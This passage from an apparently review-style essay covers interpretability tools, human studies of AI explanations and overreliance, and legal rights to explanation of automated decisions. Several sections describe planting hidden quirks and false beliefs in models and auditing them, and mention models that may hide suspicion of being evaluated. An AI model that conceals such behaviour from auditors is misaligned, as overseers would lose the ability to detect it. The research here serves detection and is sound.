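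The ten inputs were random, so investigators couldn't change one fact and see whether the answer changed. This is an important limitation for anyone choosing between internal tools and prompt edits, because such edits are the obvious outside way to find which facts matter, and gradients are used to find the same thing. *Pando* shows that gradients can add something when an investigator can only observe answers and can't trust the explanations, but not that they add anything to well-chosen experiments.

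### How researchers plant a behaviour affects the result

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from a model's internals. Minder and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves traces in its activations from which tools can often identify the planted behaviour. Mixing in unrelated training data made those tools less successful. Cywiński and colleagues took this precaution with the models that knew a word or the user's gender, using ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones.

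Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. Using seven methods, they trained 61 models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. In the most realistic method, they changed part of the data that OLMo's developers had used in a late stage of training and reran that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with its ordinary behaviour. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on some models only because their quirk was stronger.

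The success of four internal methods varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the base model. The most realistic training often produced models harder to read than those from the usual training methods. A second round of training, in which 96 fresh models learned to imitate models with quirks, often had the same effect.

These results came from small models with simple quirks, so they don't show how much, if at all, the larger studies overestimate internal tools. They do make it unsafe to assume that a tool would succeed as often on behaviours that arise in ordinary training as it does on planted ones. Models that behaved the same also differed in how readable their internals were, which supports the warning that models with the same outputs can differ internally. In this case, though, the difference limited the usefulness of the internal tools.

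### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

Karvonen and colleagues tested internal tools on unexpected behaviours from the CHIVE pipeline, such as Gemma's error about `randomNum`, rather than on planted behaviours. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim that a certain prompt edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one internal tool. The tools were activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, all of which had worked in studies of planted behaviours.

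The predictor could read the model's activations but not change anything. If it could edit the prompt, it would run the same experiment that supplied the right answer. Steering the model or replacing some of its activations would be nearly the same.

None of the tools helped to tell true claims about a model from false ones. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the AUC fell by 0.005 with activation oracles and sparse autoencoders and by 0.012 with natural-language autoencoders, and the 95% intervals for these changes all included zero. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight, but this brought no improvement.

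The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes corrected its predictions and sometimes misled it. The output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

This may be why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. To find a secret word, an investigator can look for a topic that is active inside the model but missing from the conversation. The cause of Gemma's error was already visible in the prompt, so a tool showing that the model was processing parameter names and a numerical range would add little for a predictor who had read the code.

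Karvonen and colleagues also question whether internal tools are better at suggesting causes than at testing them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The team described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. The published cause was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts for every case. But people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally included hints.

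The test covers behaviours that a clear change to the prompt can switch on or off, so anyone who can query the model can investigate them without internal tools. Karvonen and colleagues see it as a stand-in for harder questions that no prompt edit can answer cleanly, such as whether a model suspected it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They consider failure on the test a bad sign for the harder questions, but it doesn't prove that the tools would fail on those, because they may depend more on what a model represents than on which words in the prompt caused an output.

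All three tools read activations, so the result also does not show whether methods that examine the weights or trace circuits would do better. The test did not include gradient-based attribution, the only kind of internal method that clearly helped in *Pando*.

### Using an open model to explain a closed one

In all these experiments, the internal tools had access to the model being studied. People who can only query a closed model might instead study the internals of an open one and hope that the two work alike. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

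In the main experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds of "yes" changed. This change was the sentence's leave-one-out score. They compared models using *r*², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to another model's results explains. The median *r*² across pairs of models was 0.72 for their answers but only 0.45 for their sentence scores. When the researchers repeated the measurements, the scores agreed at 0.91 or better, so noise explains little of the difference.

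For the open models, they also compared attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the text. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across models, with a median *r*² of 0.90. But one model's attention barely predicted which sentences influenced another model's answers (*r*² of 0.002). Attention was therefore nearly useless for explaining a closed model's output, even though it was the internal signal most stable across models.

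The mathematics shows how models can react similarly inside and still give different answers. Let Δ*z* be the change in a model's final internal state when a sentence is deleted, and *v* the direction in that space that favours "yes" over "no". The change in the log-odds is

$$\Delta \ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Across the open models, agreement was high on how much each deletion changed the internal state (0.84), but much lower on how far the change pointed towards "yes" or "no" (0.20). Deleting a sentence might change the internal states of two models equally but change the answer of only one.

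These results don't show that internal methods in general fail to explain outputs. The study didn't test sparse autoencoders or methods that change activations, and it compared one model's internals with another model's sentence scores. It also used deletion as the standard for what influenced an answer, which favours deletion over other methods. For someone with only black-box access, the results still support deleting sentences from the closed model's own prompt where possible.

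An open model can help choose which sentences to test. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. For the third of prompts in which one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for guessing. For the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time.

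## Experiments on what people do with explanations

People may use an explanation to predict what a model will do next, to decide whether to accept its answer, or to find and fix a fault. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another. For example, someone who knows that the names `max` and `min` mislead Gemma can predict its error in other scripts, but this knowledge doesn't tell a developer how to retrain the model. Nor does a user need it to reject "2 to 9" as the range of `randomNum`, because working through the arithmetic is enough.

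Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uses "utility" to mean how well an explanation helps people achieve a goal, and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Measuring utility takes experiments with people. The participants in the studies below were mostly students, volunteers and people who do small paid tasks online. The studies of language models did not test doctors, programmers or other professionals on their own work. Professionals might do better with the same material because they can check an explanation against what they already know.

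### Predicting the model's answers

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. In one task, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again for the same new inputs. In the other task, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

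The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by giving the correct answer themselves. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested three other methods and a combination of all four. Anchor finds words or values that almost guarantee the output when they are present. The prototype method shows a typical example that resembles the input. The decision-boundary method is a counterfactual one, which edits the input step by step until the output changes. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

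| Explanation | Film reviews (62.7% without) | Income (70.7% without) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data had a clear effect. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by task instead, the prototype method improved predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 ± 8.6 points. Two of the 20 comparisons gave clear results, and chance alone would produce about one. The intervals are so wide that several of the other methods could also help by 10 points or more. Because nobody repeated the test without explanations, practice may account for some of the gains.

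An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's behaviour. In one test item, the network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The network labelled the second sentence negative, and only 7 of the 13 predictions students made after reading an explanation were right. Anchor had found that "bittersweet" almost guaranteed a positive label, but the label without that word can't be inferred from this.

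Six years later, Hong and Roth ran a similar test with a language model's written explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of each question, then predicted it again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain varied with the type of change:

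| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | 4 |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% | 4 |
| Swapped a word such as "all" for "some" | 82% | 84% | 2 |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |

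Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions, but the evidence is weak when people make the predictions. Each row is based on 100 questions. If the two rounds of predictions were independent, the standard error would be 5 to 7 points for each gain and about 2.6 points for the overall gain. The true errors are probably smaller because the same people answered both times, but an overall gain of 2 points could still easily be due to chance. When language models made the predictions instead of people, the gains were much larger, roughly 15 to 30 points, but those models agreed with the volunteers on only about 60% of the predictions.

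The volunteers' comments suggest why the type of change matters. After a minor rewording, they could usually predict the answer by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat itself, so an explanation added little. When the new question reversed an assumption, they did worse than guessing, and the explanation often didn't cover the altered condition. Explanations could also mislead them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

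### Deciding whether to accept an answer

Kim and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which matters when someone has to decide whether an answer is right. They studied the justifications that chatbots usually add to their answers, which give reasons why an answer is right but don't describe how the model reached it.

They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered every question and was right half of the time, though participants didn't know this. Each person saw a correct and an incorrect answer in each of four forms: alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, and with both. The last column is the average of people's accuracy on the two kinds of answer:

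| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their first guess. Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points for correct answers and 7 for incorrect ones, with a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. They therefore increased overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

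Sources without an explanation raised people's agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered their agreement with incorrect answers by 10. Adding an explanation undid most of the drop in agreement with incorrect answers. People agreed with 68.2% of these when they had only sources and 76.9% when they had both, almost as many as when they had neither.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click, and 20% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference. Even they accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate.

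Some explanations contradicted themselves. The one for the wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would give Brazil about half the continent's people, not two thirds. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the contradictions occurred naturally, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may also have made people more suspicious.

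In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. They then tried again with prompts that challenged ChatGPT's answers or asked for more detail. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, though it can also repeat a wrong answer.

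### Problems that people can't solve themselves

People who already know the answer to a problem don't need an explanation to judge whether a model got it right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) therefore used maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but couldn't be expected to solve such problems. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

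The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the scores that Palod and colleagues report:

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| R1's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
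| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell whether it is right. Their figures only partly support this. Showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, and led to the same accuracy as showing them arguments for and against.

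Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw the answer alone, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four conditions. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. The comparisons are also imprecise, because with 25 people in a condition, the standard error of the difference between two acceptance rates is about 7 percentage points. Two-sided arguments look promising because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers, but a larger study would have to confirm this result.

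### Putting the evidence on the screen

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), also a chapter of Sun's thesis, made evidence much easier to reach. Its 208 participants, recruited online, judged eight claims of the kind that fact-checkers investigate. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. They had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

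One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a second read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. The third read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used incorrect verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

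The explanations had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the verdicts (*p* = 0.16), and whatever effect they had didn't depend on whether the verdicts were right. The study could detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one. With an explanation, fewer people opened all the evidence, apparently because the explanation or a single document was enough. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, a far larger share than followed Theta's links.

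Participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study accepted wrong advice much less often than Kim and colleagues' participants did, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. In the fact-checking study, people could decline the verdict without giving a different answer, and they could see when the model was uncertain. The study also had no group without access to the documents, so its results don't show how much the documents reduced overreliance.

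Participants also used the documents in ways that could mislead them. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to infer how reliable each document was. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although unreliable sources can include statistics too.

### Satisfaction and performance

Asking people whether an explanation helped is cheaper than measuring whether it did. The answers can be misleading, as the comparison between having an explanation and having none shows for three studies:

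| Study | Change in people's opinion | Change in what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth | Confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 | Correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, wrong answers without sources | Rating of the justification rose from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7 | Correct decisions fell from 21.8% to 17.2% |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the verdict | Helpfulness rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 5 | No significant change in use of the verdicts |

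Kim and colleagues' participants rated explanations of wrong answers 5.51 on average and explanations of correct answers 5.52, so the ratings could not be used to tell which answers were wrong. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after 28% of wrong answers that came with an explanation, compared with 65% of wrong answers that came without one.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were better at predicting the model's output on edited inputs when they had rated the explanation more highly. On film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so they could not rule out a modest relationship. People can also underrate a useful explanation. Palod and colleagues' participants found the model's reasoning and its summaries the least helpful for understanding how it had reached an answer, but those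 who read the full reasoning were among the most accurate judges.

Results for counterfactual explanations are more mixed. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A counterfactual explanation might be that a driver would have been under the limit after two drinks instead of five, while a causal one might be that he was over it because he had five.

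Volunteers predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with descriptions that had no explanation. Counterfactuals did not make predictions more accurate than causal explanations did, although the volunteers found them more satisfying and trusted them more. The volunteers also understood explanations about categories more readily than explanations about continuous quantities. In Hase and Bansal's study, the decision-boundary method had no clear effect on predictions about edited inputs (+2.5 ± 11.6 points). Neither experiment used a language model, whose users can receive a counterfactual for a whole paragraph rather than for a few facts about a driver.

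### Finding a fault

Developers want explanations to reveal faults they don't already suspect. A common example is reliance on a spurious cue, which coincides with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. An image classifier might learn to recognise a disease from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on spurious cues they had added, then checked whether the explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a spurious cue when it didn't, which could lead a developer to waste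 time looking for a fault.

In an earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions instead. They could spot a model that was often wrong from its predictions alone.

The same difficulty could arise with text. If an attribution method highlighted "I'm hooked on being accepted", the phrase that turned a light comedy dark, a developer might dismiss the highlight as noise. A list of edits showing how often the behaviour occurred after each one would be harder to dismiss, but we would need an experiment to find out whether it helps developers.

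There is less evidence from people who debug language models. Practitioners found more bugs with CheckList, but it organises their tests and doesn't explain outputs. The human teams in Marks and colleagues' auditing game used several tools at once, and the auditor in *AuditBench* was a language model. A direct test would give two groups of developers the same faulty model and the same time to query it, but give only one group explanations. It would measure how many faults each group finds and whether their fixes work on new prompts.

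### Whether explanations help by making checks cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to improve decisions because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which would limit how much any method can help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In its simplest form, someone should check an answer when

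$$qL > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs 50 cents, a perfect check is worth 10 cents. If a mistake costs 1 cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent. An explanation that lowers *c* should lead people to check more often and accept fewer wrong answers.

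Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. In some conditions it also highlighted a path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. People could therefore catch a wrong suggestion by following the path, which took much less work than solving a large maze.

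In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced overreliance when the mazes were largest (50 by 50 squares). The reduction was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). On the smallest mazes, the reduction was close to zero, as the account predicts, because checking a path saves little effort when the maze is easy.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a reduction on the medium mazes. The estimate there was 0.92, but its interval ran from −0.31 to 2.08. They suggest these mazes may not have been hard enough. The intervals for the hard and medium mazes overlap a good deal, so the study doesn't establish that the effect was larger on the hard ones.

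The format of the explanation also mattered. When a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") replaced the highlighted path, people had to trace each step themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions on both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people without an explanation. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which supports the part of the account about benefits.

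Some of the results with language models fit the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, and a reader can catch the one about Brazil by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph. People were also much more likely to read evidence in the same window than to follow links, though this comparison is between two studies that differed in other ways. Where evidence was already easy to check, explanations made no detectable difference to reliance, perhaps because they could save readers little effort.

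The account explains Kim and colleagues' main result less well. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, it should leave overreliance unchanged, but their explanations increased it. This could happen if people take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is reliable, which would lower their estimate of *q* and give them less reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their experiments to keep trust from affecting the results, and a list of directions through a maze is unlikely to make an answer seem more reliable. A chatbot's paragraph can make checking easier and also make it seem less necessary, so whether overreliance rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

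Easy checks also help only if they can reveal the error. In the maze, every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall. But 9 of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction, so checking them for consistency would not have revealed the errors. The reader would have had to check the facts elsewhere. Explanations of a language model's answers are rarely like a maze path, which is hard to find but easy to check.

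Two-sided arguments may be another exception. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted the fewest wrong answers when given two-sided arguments, even though these take longer to read than one-sided arguments and don't let a high-school graduate verify an exam answer. If a larger study confirms the result, it would suggest that explanations can help by giving people a specific reason to doubt an answer, even when the answer is still hard to check.

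Fok also separates two ways of grading people's reliance on AI. Accepting a wrong answer is always an error when reliance is graded by outcome, but it can be sensible when graded by strategy, if the person had good reason to think the AI was more likely to be right than they were. In Kim and colleagues' pilot test, people answering from their own knowledge got each question right less than half the time. Theta was right half the time, so accepting its answer was no worse than trusting one's own guess, although Kim and colleagues count every accepted error as overreliance. A person who could easily check the answer would do better than by accepting Theta's answer or guessing.

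The account covers only decisions about whether an answer is right. It doesn't apply when someone wants to predict a model's behaviour, because there may be no correct answer to verify. In the self-driving car dilemmas, for example, the reader of a useful explanation would learn that the victims' sex affects the model's choice, and could then predict the next choice without deciding whom the car should hit. The account also doesn't cover fault-finding, where a developer may already know that the output is wrong and want to know which part of the prompt to change.

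## Explanations for people affected by a decision

An applicant can't ignore a refusal the way a chatbot user can ignore a bad answer. Suppose a lender puts each loan application into a prompt with the lender's instructions, and a language model answers "approve" or "refuse". It refuses a woman of 60 who recently took a year off to care for her father. To understand the refusal, she has to know which facts counted against her. To contest it, she needs evidence that one of those facts was wrong or shouldn't have counted. To change it, she needs to know what she can do that would lead to an approval.

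An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. If the model would have approved her at 35, she can't change her age, but she has strong evidence for a complaint about age discrimination. If it would have approved her with £6,000 more income, she knows what to aim for but has no grounds for an objection.

### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and told her only that it had weighted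 certain data about her equally.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. EU law therefore accepts a counterfactual as a possible explanation but doesn't require one.

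The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. A lender would be taking a risk if it asked its model why it had refused someone and forwarded the reply, because such replies can omit the deciding factor.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A lender that rents its language model through an online interface has its instructions, the application and the model's replies to hand over, but not the model's weights.

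The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender whose staff make the final decision may fall outside it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or the model's internals, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited for these reasons. The European consumer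 organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the date for Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended articles, which keep 2 August 2026 as the general date and postpone only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the postponed sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the date these rules start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services.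 Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

If a high-risk system was already in use on that date, the Act will cover its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The transitional article doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a system counts as a significant change.

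In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if their relevance to credit is unclear to the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so it doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision.

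The duty is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn guidance on how it applies to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), the agency told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms unless the listed reasons were the real ones. It withdrew this circular, and an earlier one on complex algorithms, on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. None concerns these notices, but one removes the "effects test", under which applicants could challenge a practice because of its unequal results. Applicants who suspect discrimination can no longer use that test under the regulation, so the stated reasons matter more to them.

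| Law | What the applicant can obtain | Must it include a counterfactual? | Must it include the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | No, but one may be enough | No, and a formula alone is not enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No |
| US Regulation B | The specific, principal reasons | No | No |

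Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the reasons. Under the CFPB's commentary, they can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed or the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 5 for length of residence. If people who barely passed average 30 and 20, her weakest factor is residence, 15 points below the average. If all applicants average 45 and 22, her weakest factor is income, 25 points below. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so when a system scores many factors, the choice of average can determine whether the lender tells her about a particular one. A language model that reads an application as text doesn't give points for each factor. The lender would have to measure each factor's effect by editing the application, and would face the same choice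 of comparison.

### From a counterfactual to advice

Recourse is what a person affected by a decision can do to obtain a different one. A counterfactual describes an application that the system would have approved, but the applicant may be unable to make the changes it requires. She can't become younger or undo a missed payment. Restricting the search for counterfactuals to facts she can change avoids advice she can't follow, but it also hides any effect of her age, which she would need to know about to contest the decision.

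Changing one fact may also change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that advice should therefore recommend actions and take their consequences into account. Let *x* be the applicant's record, *a* an action, *x*<sub>a</sub> her record after the action and everything that follows from it, and *f* the decision system. Causal recourse is the solution to

$$\min_a\;\text{cost}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_a)=\text{approve}$$

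In an invented example, a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to three times the number of years in their current job, and approves applicants who score 45 or more. Someone who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for 3 years scores 30 + 9 = 39. The lender says that £36,000 would have been enough, so the applicant finds a new job at that salary. But the years in the current job go back to zero, and the score falls to 36. A £6,000 raise in the old job would have worked, as would two more years there on the same pay, but a new job would have had to pay £45,000.

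A change can also have side effects that help the applicant. If the system counts savings, a raise may increase those too, so a smaller raise than the counterfactual suggests could be enough.

Predicting how a better-paid job would affect the decision on someone's application requires a causal model of the applicant's life, which prompt experiments can't provide. When an investigator edits the income in an application and runs the language model again, the result shows how the model responds to the edited text. It doesn't show what else in a real application would change with the new job.

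Language models also make an easy kind of recourse possible. If a refusal depended on how the applicant worded a personal statement, she could reword it in a minute and apply again, though her ability to repay wouldn't have changed. Telling her to reword it would be good advice, but if rewording can change the decision, that suggests the lender shouldn't be using the model this way.

### Decisions that may not repeat

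Advice is useful only if the system would respond to the next application as it would have to this one. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, a bank would have granted a loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower. If the system samples its answers, the bank might say that the lower amount would have raised the chance of approval from 20% to 90%, so the applicant would know that one in ten such applications still fails.

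She would also know that she might be approved if she applied again without changing anything. If the model refuses an application 70% of the time, someone who submits it three times has a 66% chance of at least one approval. This rewards persistence, which is hard to justify as a lending policy. If the lender ran the model 15 times and followed the majority, it would refuse the same application about 95% of the time. This would make the decision more consistent but no better justified. An applicant approved in nearly half of the runs could reasonably ask for a person to review her application, but she needs to know the rate to make that argument.

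The lender's instructions are also part of the prompt. If the lender adds a line asking the model to be cautious about gaps in employment, an applicant who would previously have been approved may be refused. Editing only her application would correctly identify the gap as a reason for the refusal, but not the instruction that made it matter. Testing the application with and without that line would show the instruction's effect. The courts would have to decide whether the GDPR's "procedure and principles" include such instructions, but an explanation that left out a decisive one would be hard to describe as complete.

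The model may also change before she applies again. Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactuals as showing what would change a decision under the current model. A lender that rents its model may have to switch when the provider retires the old version, and after that nobody can rerun the old version to check the original explanation.

There is little evidence on how often this matters. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many of a language model's refusals, or of their counterfactuals, still hold after both repeated runs and a change of model version. The clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs shows that repetition alone can matter, but it wasn't deciding on applications. Gao and colleagues' hiring audit found that the effect of an applicant's name differed between older and newer models, but didn't test whether advice based on one model would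 work with the next. A direct test would run each original application and its counterfactual 30 times on both versions and count how often the change still turned a refusal into an approval.

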